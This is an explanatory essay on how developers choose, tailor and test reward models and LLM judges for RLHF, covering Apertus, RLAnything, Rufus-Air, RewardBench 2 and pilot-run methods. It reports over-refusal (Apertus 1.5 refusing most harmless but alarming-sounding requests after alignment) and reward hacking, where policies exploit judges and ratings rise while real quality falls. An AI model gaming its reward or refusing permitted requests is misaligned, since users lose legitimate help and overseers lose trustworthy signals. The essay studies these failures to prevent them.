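To label its pairs, a company can use people who follow a written guide or a language model with the rules in its prompt. People can notice a case the guide misses and ask about it, but they are slow. At two minutes per comparison, 10,000 pairs take about 330 hours, and if a rule changes, they have to recheck every pair it affects. With a language model, the company edits the prompt and reruns the labelling.

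The errors also differ in kind. Other annotators' correct labels partly offset one annotator's slip on a single pair, but a judge that misapplies a rule will tend to do so on every similar prompt, and the reward model will learn the mistake as if it were the rule.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) tested how well model judges apply someone else's preferences by having three of them rank four answers from the point of view of a described persona. The judges agreed with human raters on about 55% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance, and picked the same best answer about 25% of the time, which is no better than chance. Reversing the order of the answers changed the Qwen judge's choice of winner in 44% of cases. The human raters also often disagreed with one another, so the low agreement is not entirely due to the judges. The matched comparison included only 32 cases, and a persona's taste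 is harder to apply than a written rule.

The choice of judge model can also change the conclusion. In *PolyAlign* (2026), a Llama judge rated one training method about as highly as ordinary fine-tuning, while a Qwen judge rated it much lower. The researchers suspect that general-purpose judges give higher scores to a familiar assistant style. If so, these judges could penalize an unusual voice even when a company wants one.

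Even a small number of human labels can improve a judge. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that adding human-labelled examples to a judge's prompt raised its agreement score from 0.80 to 0.86 on a validation set. The number of questions on which the judge was too harsh or too lenient about completeness fell from seven to five. The gain was modest and the test was small, but adding the examples took little effort.

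*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a more thorough check at OpenAI. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the company's full rules for model behaviour, a conversation, and a short rubric saying what compliance means in that conversation. The rubrics made the grader more accurate, although in theory the rules alone should be enough. To test a rubric, the team wrote hypothetical responses, had people label each one as compliant or not, and checked whether the rubric led to the same verdict. When it didn't, someone worked out whether the rubric, the grader or the human label was wrong.

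Guo and Wolfe use this grader to evaluate finished models, not to train them, and the suite has only 596 prompts. Writing a rubric by hand for each of 100,000 training prompts would be impractical, but a company could still run the same check on a few hundred pairs before using a judge to label the rest.

### What the published documents feed into training

Several companies now publish the principles they want their models to follow, but few say exactly how those principles become rewards. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays a crucial role in training Anthropic's model Claude. When Anthropic released the constitution in January 2026, it explained that Claude uses the text to produce synthetic training data, including conversations, responses in line with its values and "rankings of possible responses".

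Reward models learn from rankings, so Anthropic evidently uses written principles as a source of preference labels. The announcement does not specify how many rankings Anthropic uses, whether it trains a separate reward model on them, how much human-labelled data it adds, or how often people check the rankings. Some training on principles needs no reward. Anthropic has also experimented with fine-tuning a base model on synthetic documents, including fictional stories and texts about who Claude is.

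OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. When OpenAI introduced it in 2024, it planned to use the Spec as guidelines for researchers and AI trainers working on RLHF, the traditional role of an annotator's guide. It also planned to explore how far models could learn directly from the text. RTInsights' *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning* adds that OpenAI had not yet used the Spec in the form it introduced, though parts of it came from existing RLHF documentation.

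OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and deliberately leaves out the exact training recipe, because the recipe may change while the desired behaviour stays the same. Different kinds of behaviour also need different techniques. So another company can't copy a reward model from it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, in part because a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons.

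Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct is not yet an example of either approach. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that Microsoft had not used the draft in training and that a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027.

### The Swiss charter, from judge to policy

The Apertus reports are far more open and even include the wording of the judge's prompt. For the first version, the team split its prompts by topic. A public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored answers on ordinary topics, where most people agree about what makes an answer good. For disputed moral, political and social topics, Qwen3-32B scored each answer against the Swiss AI Charter, eleven articles on matters such as neutrality, privacy and human control.

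The judge rated each answer from 1 to 9, and the team averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. If the judge put 60% on 7 and 40% on 8, the score was 7.4. The judge then compared the five best answers in pairs to rank them more finely.

Scores from Skywork and ratings from 1 to 9 have nothing in common, so the team converted both to percentiles:

$$R_q(x,y) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \mathbb{1}\big[R(x,y_j) \le R(x,y)\big],$$

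where $y_1$ to $y_{10}$ are ten answers that the policy wrote to prompt $x$ before this stage of training. An answer that scores at least as high as eight of them gets 0.8, whichever source the score came from. This lets a developer use a general reward model and a house judge in one training run without either swamping the other. The price is that a large difference in quality and a trivial one can look the same.

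To check that the Charter reflected Swiss values, the team surveyed 163 residents, and 97.3% of non-neutral responses agreed that chatbots should follow the principles. But most people will agree that an AI system should prevent harm. The hard part is deciding which of two answers does so, and neither the survey nor the test of the judge addressed that. For the test, the team used Qwen3-32B to make a good answer worse step by step, then checked whether the judge could put the versions in order. This shows that the judge can recognise declining quality, but not that Swiss residents would agree with its choice between two competent answers about immigration.

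In version 1.5, the team replaced the Skywork model with a Qwen judge and moved the Charter to a short final stage, which only the 8-billion-parameter release includes. The policy writes an answer, and the judge reads it alongside the Charter and writes feedback. Training then recomputes the policy's next-word probabilities with the feedback in the prompt, and moves the policy towards those probabilities when the feedback is absent. This stage uses no score, so it needs no reward model.

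*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports the developers' measurements of how well the 8-billion-parameter model followed the Charter after each training stage.

| Training stage | What it rewards or teaches | Charter score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitating example answers | 33 |
| Reinforcement learning | Answers that a program can check | 34 |
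| Online DPO | Helpfulness, according to the judge | 57 |
| Charter feedback | The Charter | 67 |

More than two thirds of the gain came from a judge that was not given the Charter. The 70-billion-parameter release was trained without the Charter stage and scored 72. One likely reason is that the Charter's first two articles call for clear, useful answers and sound reasoning, which any general reward would encourage. A company that measures success against its whole rulebook could credit its tailored reward for gains that a public one would also have produced. It would learn more by scoring the rules that differ from other companies' rules.

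The 10 points from the Charter stage took little compute. The stage used 8,354 prompts and ran for two hours on 128 GPUs. Online DPO for the same model took up to 12 hours on 24 nodes, eight of which only ran the judge.

### Judges trained for the task

Raychev and colleagues directly compared tailored and off-the-shelf judges for creative writing. They used a 32-billion-parameter reference judge to label pairs of stories, then trained 4-billion-parameter judges on its labels. Next, they trained 4-billion-parameter policies, some with these judges and others with versions of the same model that had not been trained on the labels. The reference judge also rated the policies, and the table gives the highest rating each one reached.

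| Kind of judge | Policy's peak, untrained judge | Policy's peak, trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only a verdict | 476 | 961 |
| Reasons before its verdict | 542 | 803 |

On this scale, a lead of 485 points means winning about 94% of comparisons, and a lead of 261 points about 82%. Tailoring clearly improved the results by the standard the judges were tailored to. The results don't show whether people would prefer the stories, because the reference judge both supplied the labels and graded the results. For a company with firm rules of its own, how well the output meets those rules is more relevant than whether people prefer it.

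The policy trained with the reasoning judge did not keep its gain. Between steps 320 and 460, its reference rating fell from a peak while the reasoning judge's rating of it rose from 1,808 to 1,971. The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable. A developer watching only the tailored judge's ratings would have seen steady progress, but the reference ratings imply that the policy at step 320 would have beaten the one at step 460 about 85% of the time.

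By step 460 the policy had a lower rating than the one trained with the untrained judge, but ten steps earlier it had led by 577 to 414. The ratings swung too much for the final comparison to show which judge was better.

All the judges had learned only from human-written stories. Retraining them on newly labeled stories from the policy's later steps might have prevented the decline, but Raychev and colleagues did not try this. In their experiments with the same reasoning judge, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and an 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. Stronger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, so a schedule for retraining the reward model that suits a small policy could be too slow for a large one.

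The study also found that a reasoning judge saved at step 250 of its training (79.2% accuracy) produced a better policy than the version saved at step 300 (82.3%), so intermediate versions are worth keeping. A larger judge also helped. With the policy fixed at 4 billion parameters, moving from a 4-billion to a 14-billion-parameter verdict-only judge raised the policy's peak from 1,488 to 1,719 in a separate set of ratings. A company with several sizes of its own model therefore has some reason to build the reward model from a larger one than the policy.

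### Updating both models together

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, take retraining to its limit and update the reward model at every step of the policy's training. Their tasks are computer use, text-based games and coding, where a program can check whether the policy succeeded in the end. The reward model judges each action along the way as good (+1) or bad (−1), several times over. The reward for action $i$ combines the two sources:

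$$R_i = O + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_{i,j},$$

where $O$ is +1 if the whole attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed, and $S_{i,1}$ to $S_{i,m}$ are the $m$ judgements of that action. The reward model is trained too, and judgement $j$ earns it $R_i \times S_{i,j}$.

Suppose the reward model rates an action good twice and bad once, so its average judgement is 1/3. If the attempt succeeded, $R_i$ is 1 + 1/3, or about 1.33. Each favourable judgement gets that reward, and the unfavourable one gets an equal penalty. If the attempt failed, $R_i$ is −1 + 1/3, or about −0.67, and the unfavourable judgement is rewarded instead. The average judgement always lies between −1 and +1, so it can cancel the real outcome but never override it, which keeps the reward model from drifting towards agreeing with itself.

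The table compares a fixed reward model with one that learned alongside the policy.

| Task | Policy accuracy, fixed reward model | Policy accuracy, updated reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 48.3 | 49.6 |
| Computer use, unfamiliar kinds of task | 19.8 | 20.0 |
| Text game | 51.1 | 55.6 |
| Text game, unfamiliar tasks | 59.3 | 61.8 |
| Coding (LiveBench) | 38.8 | 40.0 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 31.4 | 31.7 |
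| Coding (CodeContests) | 25.8 | 26.5 |

Every difference is an improvement, but most are small. The 1.3-point gain in computer use is about three tasks out of 230. The reward model often improved much more than the policy. In coding, where the reward model writes tests for the policy's programs, the share of correct tests on LiveBench rose from 27.8% to 73.3%, but the policy gained only 1.2 points.

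The method depends on a trustworthy final outcome. When the team gave the reward model's own judgements four times as much weight in its training, the model's accuracy at predicting outcomes fell from 62.4% to 60.2%. A company training for tone, refusals or political neutrality has no program to supply the outcome $O$. People who know the rules would have to provide fresh labels instead, and they can't do that at every step. It is more realistic to retrain the reward model between runs, or at a few planned points during a run.

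### A public reward model and no new labels

In *Rufus-Air*, by contrast, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon used a downloaded reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and collected no new human labels. They trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, in eight stages and used the reward model in the last. They mainly wanted a recipe that other teams could reproduce from public parts, which an in-house reward model would have prevented.

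They put this stage last, after training with rewards that are harder to game, because a learned reward is easy to game. They also subtracted a penalty for overly long answers, but only when the raw score was positive. The released model comes from iteration 29 of the run.

The team put most of its effort into finding prompts that suited the reward model. It scored the existing answers in three public data sets and then ran training experiments.

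| Source of prompts | Gap between average scores of chosen and rejected answers | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 6.65 | Reward rose slowly, while science and instruction following got worse |
| HH-RLHF, unfiltered | Not given | Coding and instruction following got worse |
| HH-RLHF, filtered | 4.18 | Used for the released model |

The reward model's scores for good and bad answers were furthest apart on HelpSteer3, so a developer who chose prompts by that gap would have picked the wrong ones. Prompts with complicated instructions or tool use were also unsuitable, because the reward model couldn't reliably detect whether an answer met all the conditions. A developer who downloads a reward model has to fit the training run to it. That is fine for a general chat assistant, but a company can't drop the prompts its customers send.

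Within those limits, the result was good. On Arena-Hard v2, again judged by a language model, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the other benchmarks the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. GLM's own developers still did better on creative writing, with 60.3%, although their recipe differs in every stage.

The reward model comes from the Qwen family and the policy from GLM, so this is another case where the two did not need to share a lineage. Chang and colleagues did not train a tailored reward model for comparison, and one might have done better or worse. They also wanted this stage to make answers harmless, but none of the benchmarks in their main comparison tests that. A team that wants a generally better assistant, plans a short run and can check the outcome has a strong case for starting with a public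 reward model. That case weakens once the company's rules differ from the usual ones.

### Labelling mistakes that become policy

Tailoring a reward model to a company also builds in the company's mistakes. Random labeling mistakes do limited damage because, as with labels pooled from two firms, a minority of contrary labels narrows the score gap between two answers without reversing it. With 10% of the labels wrong, the better answer still scores about 2.2 higher.

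Consistent labelling mistakes are worse. Suppose a company's guide forbids legal advice, and its annotators wrongly apply this to general questions about how leases work. Nearly all the labels on such questions will favour refusal, so the policy will learn to refuse them. The reward model's accuracy on held-out test pairs will still look excellent, because the same annotators labelled those pairs. The mistakes may also affect other topics, as happened when researchers trained reward models on a narrow set of harmful preferences.

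Apertus 1.5 shows how far an in-house reward can go wrong without lowering average scores. After alignment, the smaller model refused 81.5% of harmless requests that merely sound harmful, up from 3.6% after supervised fine-tuning. The larger model's refusal rate on these requests rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Average scores for chat, knowledge, safety and the Charter all increased.

The written principles are probably not the main cause, because most of the increase came during DPO, when the online judge scored only helpfulness, and the larger model never had the Charter stage. The judge may have scored cautious answers to alarming-sounding requests slightly above the rest. Picking the highest and lowest of 8 or 12 answers would then have turned that slight preference into a consistent one. Reading a sample of the chosen answers to such requests would show whether this happened.

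A random audit can easily miss this kind of problem. If a misread rule affects 2% of the labels, an audit of 150 pairs would turn up only about three errors on average, and these would look like ordinary slips. It is better to draw a few dozen pairs for each rule, including harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, and have the rule's author label them without seeing the existing labels.

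## Choosing a reward model by several measures

A developer with a dozen candidate reward models cannot practically train a policy with each one. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 takes about 8 minutes to run on an average 8-billion-parameter model, while each of their PPO runs took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. If the benchmark needs one GPU, a single PPO run uses as much GPU time as benchmarking nearly 6,000 reward models. It makes sense to run the quick checks on every candidate and train policies with only the two or three that pass.

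| Check | Failure it catches | Rough cost for an 8B candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Use, tokenizer, licence and speed | The reward model can't serve the planned run | Some reading and a speed test |
| Domain scores on a public benchmark | A weak domain hidden by a good average | 8 minutes |
| Private test set | Verdicts that break the company's own rules | 13 hours of labelling, once for all candidates |
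| Scores on the policy's own answers | Scores too close together, or in the wrong order, on the answers that matter | 6 minutes of scoring |
| Probes for length, style and values | Rewards for qualities nobody asked for | Minutes of scoring |
| Pilot run, a tenth of full length | Slow learning, side effects and early reward hacking | 77 GPU-hours |
| Full PPO run | Late reward hacking | 768 GPU-hours |

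The figures for the benchmark and the full run come from Malik and colleagues, and the others are estimates. Training a new 8B reward model took them 64 GPU-hours per pass over the data, about a twelfth of the compute for a PPO run. Adding an in-house model to the list of candidates therefore takes relatively little compute.

### Use, tokenizer, licence and speed

The intended use comes first because it determines which later checks matter. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares several ways of training a reward model from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Three of the reward models did about equally well at best-of-N sampling, but when used for PPO, two of them soon made the policy worse through reward hacking. A developer who plans to train a policy therefore can't rely on a best-of-N trial, but one who only needs best-of-N can choose by accuracy and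 skip the checks on score spread.

A reward model whose tokenizer differs from the policy's is an obstacle in only some training software. At Nvidia, Wang, Lee and colleagues take the policy's answer as text, join it to the question in the reward model's own chat format, and have the reward model score the result, which works with any tokenizer. But a PPO value network must take the policy's own tokens as input, so a developer who wants to initialize that network from the reward model still needs the two tokenizers to match.

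The licence check should cover the reward model, its base model and the answers it was trained on. The terms can vary widely. Among the models that generated RewardBench 2's answers, some have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, the Llama models have Meta's community licences, and the outputs of GPT-4o and Claude are subject to their providers' terms of service.

Speed matters because the reward model scores every answer the policy generates in training. A model that finishes RewardBench 2 in eight minutes scores about 15 answers a second. At that rate, scoring 300,000 answers, the number in the Tulu 3 team's PPO runs, would take nearly six hours. A 70-billion-parameter reward model takes 30 minutes to finish the benchmark, so it would need about 21 hours to score the same number of answers. Using more GPUs would shorten the wait but not reduce the cost.

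### Domain scores instead of the average

RewardBench 2's overall score hides large differences between domains.

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 | 74.1 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
| Math | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 | 69.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 96.4 |
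| Focus | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 | 90.3 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 | 86.2 |
| *Overall* | *84.1* | *79.5* | *76.5* | *76.5* |

Skywork's model scores 4.6 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro overall but 12.2 points lower in maths, so by this measure Gemini would be the better judge for a maths tutor. Claude Opus 4 and INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B have the same overall score but differ by almost 9 points on Factuality.

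Scores in domains with few prompts are noisy, so some gaps between models may be due to chance. With 183 maths prompts, the margin of error on the difference between Skywork and Gemini is about 7 or 8 points, and the 12-point gap is well outside it. The 4.4-point gap in precise instruction following, measured on 160 prompts, could easily be due to chance.

A reward model's training data can change its scores in individual categories while barely changing its average. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the Tulu pairs alone and on the Skywork pairs alone. The Tulu version scored 69.4 overall and the Skywork version 70.5, but the Skywork version scored 12.9 points lower on Factuality and 16.1 points higher on Focus. Across all five 8B-class base models that they trained on each set separately, the Skywork versions scored 8.5 to 12.9 points lower on Factuality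 and 7.4 to 22.4 points higher on Focus. If a candidate's category scores don't suit a product, retraining the same base model on other data may fix that.

Calibration can be computed from the same benchmark run. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) turns a reward model's scores for the four answers into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by their sum. Scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0 give the first answer a probability of 71%. The test then groups the prompts by the probability of the top-scoring answer and compares that probability with how often the answer is right:

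$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|,$$

where ECE stands for expected calibration error, $n_b$ is the number of prompts in group $b$, and $n$ is the total. If answers with a probability of 71% are right only half the time, the reward model's score gaps are too wide for what it knows. Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate, but the correlation with the leaderboard score was imperfect. This check matters most when the training algorithm uses raw scores. Dividing every score by a constant can change the calibration without changing the ranking, and GRPO usually rescales the scores anyway.

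### A private test set

A public benchmark can't measure agreement with a company's own rules, so the company needs its own test pairs. The prompts should come from the planned training run, with extra prompts for important rules that seldom apply. About half of the answers should come from the model being trained and half from other models, so that the company can measure both on-policy and off-policy accuracy with one labelled set.

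If a reward model's accuracy on $n$ items is $a$, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

With 400 items and 75% accuracy, the margin of error is about 4 points either way. It would be 8.5 points with 100 items and 2.1 with 1,600, so halving it takes four times as many labels. The margin for a single rule is much wider. If the 400 items are spread evenly over eight rules, each rule has 50, and a score of 75% on one of them could be off by 12 points.

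Suppose two candidates score 75% and 79% on the 400 items. Treated as separate samples, the gap of 4 points has a margin of error of nearly 6, which settles nothing. But both candidates judged the same items, and the ones that both got right or both got wrong say nothing about which is better. A paired comparison uses only the rest. If $b$ items were right only for the second candidate and $c$ only for the first, the gap and its standard error are

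$$\frac{b-c}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With $b = 28$ and $c = 12$, the gap is still 4 points, but the margin of error falls to 3.1. Two equally good candidates would split 40 disputed items at least this unevenly only about 2% of the time. Pairing helps most when the candidates mostly agree. If they had disagreed on 120 items and split them 68 to 52, the gap would be the same, but the margin would be 5.4.

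Picking the highest scorer from a long list of candidates adds another error. If ten candidates were each 75% accurate and their mistakes were independent, the highest scorer would get about 78% on a 400-item test by luck. Real candidates share many mistakes, which reduces the effect, but a developer should still retest the highest scorer on new items before relying on its score.

### The policy's own answers

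For the next check, the current policy generates about 10 answers to each of 500 prompts, and every candidate reward model scores the same answers. The developer puts each candidate's scores on a common scale and calculates the reward variance, which is the average spread of scores among answers to the same prompt. The developer can also combine these scores with the labelled pairs to calculate harm-aware accuracy, which does not count a mistake when the wrong answer scores below the policy's average.

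Low variance suggests that training may be slow, but the six-policy test by Razin and colleagues showed that having the highest variance is not a reason to choose a reward model. Their combined measure is the plain average of variance and accuracy, so a reward model with a variance of 0.30 and 70% accuracy scores 0.50, and one with a variance of 0.60 and 62% accuracy scores 0.61. I would use variance only to reject candidates, since the combined measure was a poor predictor in one of the repeats.

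The spread in scores should also be larger than the reward model's noise. One rough way to measure the noise is to make a trivial change to an answer, such as replacing a word with a synonym, and score it again. If such changes typically shift the score by as much as the gap between two different answers' scores, much of what the policy learns will be noise.

### Probes for length, style and values

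A probe changes one quality of an answer and leaves the rest alone. To test length, the developer pads 100 good answers with sentences that add nothing and measures the average change in score. To test style, the developer can add headings and bullet points to the same answers. Dividing each average change by the typical spread in scores among the policy's answers shows how strong the incentive is. If padding raises the score by half of that spread, the policy will probably learn to pad.

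A company can test a reward model for value leanings by having it score pairs of answers that both follow the company's rules, where one is, say, warmer and the other franker. If the model consistently scores one kind higher, it has a leaning the company didn't ask for. Scoring single words, as Christian and colleagues did, is quicker, but single words are less like real answers.

When a judge writes out its reasoning, a company can check that reasoning as well as the verdict. In Lai and colleagues' method, a second model lists the facts that decide the comparison according to a reference explanation, then checks whether the judge's reasoning includes them. On RewardBench 2, split into pairs, the reasoning versions of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had similar accuracy (92.6% and 91.9%), but 3.4% of GPT-5's correct verdicts and 18.9% of DeepSeek's had unsound reasons. A judge's reasoning may also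 get worse while its accuracy holds steady. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B only to give correct verdicts, its accuracy went from 87.9% to 88.1%, while the share of unsound reasons rose from 20.1% to 29.0%.

### A short pilot run

Each of the two or three remaining candidates trains a copy of the real policy for a short time. The comparison of reward models in *EnGRICH* (2026) is a good template for this pilot. It ran GRPO for 100 steps under four conditions, changing only the reward model and keeping the starting policy, prompts and settings the same. It then graded the policies on three benchmarks, using evaluators independent of the reward models.

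*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, warns against ever evaluating a trained policy only with the reward model used to train it, because the policy has learned to exploit that model. It recommends tracking several measures together, including human preference against a baseline, preference corrected for length, safety violations, and drift from the starting model.

The outside measures should include skills that the reward model isn't meant to improve. Nvidia's RLHF stage raised its unified 8B model from 70.0 to 90.1 on ArenaHard, but cut its score from 70.8 to 50.1 on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey exact constraints. A pilot judged only on ArenaHard would have missed this drop. Wang, Lee and colleagues attribute it to overlap between the prompts of the two tasks and to a reward model whose criteria for a good answer can conflict with strict constraints.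 They recovered the lost performance in a later training stage that used programs to check the constraints.

The pilot should use the prompts planned for the full run. Wang, Lee and colleagues found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. Leaving maths prompts in the RLHF stage also lowered their model's score on the 2025 AIME by about 2%.

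Testing reward models on a smaller policy than the one the company plans to train would save money. *Personalized RewardBench* compares reward models using a policy of only half a billion parameters, explaining that a weak policy makes it easier to credit gains to the reward model. But Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model differed from one small policy to another, so a pilot with a stand-in policy may pick the wrong reward model.

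Pilot results are also noisy. Two pairs of nearly identical runs by Malik and colleagues differed by 0.8 and 1.3 points, which suggests, very roughly, that two single runs can differ by about 2 points through chance alone. Averaging three runs per candidate would reduce this to a little over 1 point. Pilots can also be too short to reveal a problem. A policy in Raychev and colleagues' study improved until step 320 and then declined, and one of Nvidia's runs collapsed after step 350. A 100-step pilot would have missed both problems, so the full run still needs outside tests at regular checkpoints.

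### Predicting a run from earlier ones

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) proposes a way to preview the outcome of reinforcement learning without running it. The method combines several existing policies, each trained from the same starting model with a different reward, to imitate the policy that a new reward would produce.

It relies on the result that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights $\alpha_k$, the exponentials multiply, and the best policy for the new reward is

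$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\prod_k \left(\frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha_k},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy trained with old reward $k$. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equal odds, one trained policy prefers the first by 4 to 1, and another prefers the second by 4 to 1. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the combined odds are $4^{0.75} \times 4^{-0.25} = 2$ to 1 for the first answer.

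Hamidieh and colleagues find the weights by scoring a small set of answers with the new reward model. They subtract the average score for each prompt and fit what remains to the policies' log-ratios, $\log(\pi_k/\pi_{\text{start}})$, by linear regression. About 100 prompts with four answers each were enough in their tests with simple programmed rewards. The system then writes text by applying the product rule to one token at a time, which only approximates the formula for whole answers.

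Most new rewards are not exact sums of old ones, so the method includes a coverage score, which is the share of the new reward's variation on held-out answers that the old policies' log-ratios explain. Hamidieh and colleagues tested 50 rewards by leaving each out and predicting its trained policy from the rest. They counted a prediction as a failure if it recovered less than half of the gain in reward and was no closer to the real trained policy than the starting model was. Predictions failed for 3 of the 23 rewards with better coverage and 15 of the other 27.

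One test used the RewardBench 2 leader, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, as the new reward. The method recovered the whole gain when it used five policies trained with smaller Skywork reward models. In that case, its prediction was closer to the real trained policy than a second training run was on 325 of 347 prompts. The method recovered only 60% of the gain when it used nine policies trained with other developers' reward models, while simple best-of-16 sampling recovered 70%. The Skywork result is less surprising because the smaller models learned from the same preference data as the large one. The best smaller model alone explained 84% of the variation in the large model's scores within prompts.

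The gain here is measured by the new reward model's own score. The method therefore predicts what a policy will learn from a reward model, and the developer still has to judge whether the result is good. In principle, they could do so by reading the predicted answers before paying for a training run. But Hamidieh and colleagues have not tested whether the method predicts unintended effects, and a rare exploit missing from the scored answers could make a prediction wrong without lowering its coverage. Most of their experiments used a policy with 0.6 billion parameters.

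The amount of work also depends on which policies a company already has. Training five policies just to preview three candidate reward models would be wasteful. A team that keeps the policies from past runs could preview new reward models with little extra work, until it changes the starting model and has to build the collection again.

### Combining the measures

By this point a developer has perhaps ten numbers for each candidate. The safest way to begin is to set a minimum score on each measure, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model misjudges, and a strength in one area doesn't protect against a weakness in another. Frick and colleagues' results fit this, since their predictions were best when they rated each reward model by a score close to that of its weakest category. The minimums should allow for sampling error, since a candidate that scores 72% on 50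 items has not clearly missed a minimum of 75%.

A developer can rule out more candidates, without deciding which measures matter most, by removing any that another candidate dominates. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. In Malik and colleagues' table of 21 top models, the leading Skywork model beats nine of the others in all six domains. Of the remaining 11, seven score higher than it only on Ties. A developer who doesn't care about Ties has four rivals left to consider, one of which is ahead only on Safety, by 0.2 points.

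Weights are needed only for what is left, and they should come from the product. Suppose maths gets a weight of $w$ and the other five domains share the rest equally. Skywork's model averages 85.4 on those five and Gemini 2.5 Pro 77.4, so Gemini comes out ahead when

$$89.8w + 77.4(1-w) > 77.6w + 85.4(1-w),$$

which is true once $w$ passes about 40%. The official average gives maths 17%. If the choice changes with a small change in the weights, the candidates are too close to separate this way, and both should go into the pilot.

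The developer should write down the thresholds and weights before looking at the scores. Otherwise, with ten measures, they can easily find a reason to choose the candidate they already liked.

### A choice among 17 reward models

Malik and colleagues' PPO runs show how much the order of the checks can matter, because the outcome of every possible choice is known. The policy scored 54.1 before training. The gains below are calculated from their results.

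| Rule for choosing | RewardBench 2 score of the choice | Gain after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Highest RewardBench 2 score | 72.9 | +0.4 |
| Highest best-of-16 result | 72.9 | +0.4 |
| Matching lineage and prompts, then at random | 6.1 to 68.7 | +3.3 on average |
| Matching lineage and prompts, then highest RewardBench 2 score | 68.7 | +5.7 |
| Matching lineage and prompts, score above 45, then at random | 49.8 to 68.7 | +6.0 on average |
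| Matching lineage and prompts, then highest best-of-16 result | 67.9 | +6.3 |
| Best choice in hindsight | 55.6 | +6.6 |

Choosing the reward model with the top benchmark score gains almost nothing from the training run. Filtering first for matching lineage and prompts, then taking the top score, recovers most of the possible gain. After the filter, the benchmark is useful only for removing the three deliberately bad reward models. Without those three, a random pick does as well as the top score, and the differences among the last four rows are within the noise. The filter's benefit comes entirely from matching lineage, since dropping the prompt requirement would not change which model is chosen by top score.

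This test favors the filter, which was learned from the same 17 runs. Dou and colleagues' experiment with four finished assistants is a fairer test. There, choosing the largest reward model from the policy's own family would have given the best result for both Qwen policies. The Llama policy would have ended 0.4 points below its best result and the InternLM policy 2.4 points below, with a gain of 1.6 instead of 4.0. Choosing the largest reward model from any family would have been best for all four policies. Yet the largest of Frick and colleagues' nine reward models, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-ranked policy. Each of these simple rules works in one experiment and fails in another, which is the main argument for running a pilot with one's own policy.

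### The missing test of the whole procedure

A fair objection is that nobody has shown that a scorecard of this kind reliably predicts training results. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) concludes that accuracy-type measures are not enough to predict results, whether a reward model guides a policy's answers or trains the policy. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, even measures adapted to the policy correlated with results at less than 0.4. The trend was similar when the researchers changed the prompts, the ground truth and how they graded the policies. Combining weak measures does not guarantee a strong one, especially if they all fail on the same reward models.

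The objection applies more to ranking good candidates with a scorecard than to rejecting bad ones, since a reward model that breaks the company's rules on a third of test items is a poor choice whatever the correlations are. The procedure also uses the earlier checks only to eliminate candidates, and makes the final choice with the pilot, which measures a trained policy directly. The remaining risk is that an early check rejects a candidate that would have trained the policy well. The small InternLM reward model that suited one policy best would have been rejected this way because of its low RewardBench 2 score. Most developers would accept that loss, because training with the same model ruined two other policies. A team with spare compute could include one rejected candidate in each pilot to see how often its thresholds are wrong.

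To test the measures properly, researchers would have to score a large set of reward models on every measure, publish their predictions, and only then train the policies. They would need about 29 reward models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. At 768 GPU-hours a run, this would take about 22,000 GPU-hours for one policy, or about 40% of the compute Malik and colleagues used for all their experiments. Researchers would then have to repeat the test with other policies, because the best reward model depends on the policy. A company that trains models regularly could gather similar evidence more slowly by recording every candidate's scores before each pilot and comparing them with the results.
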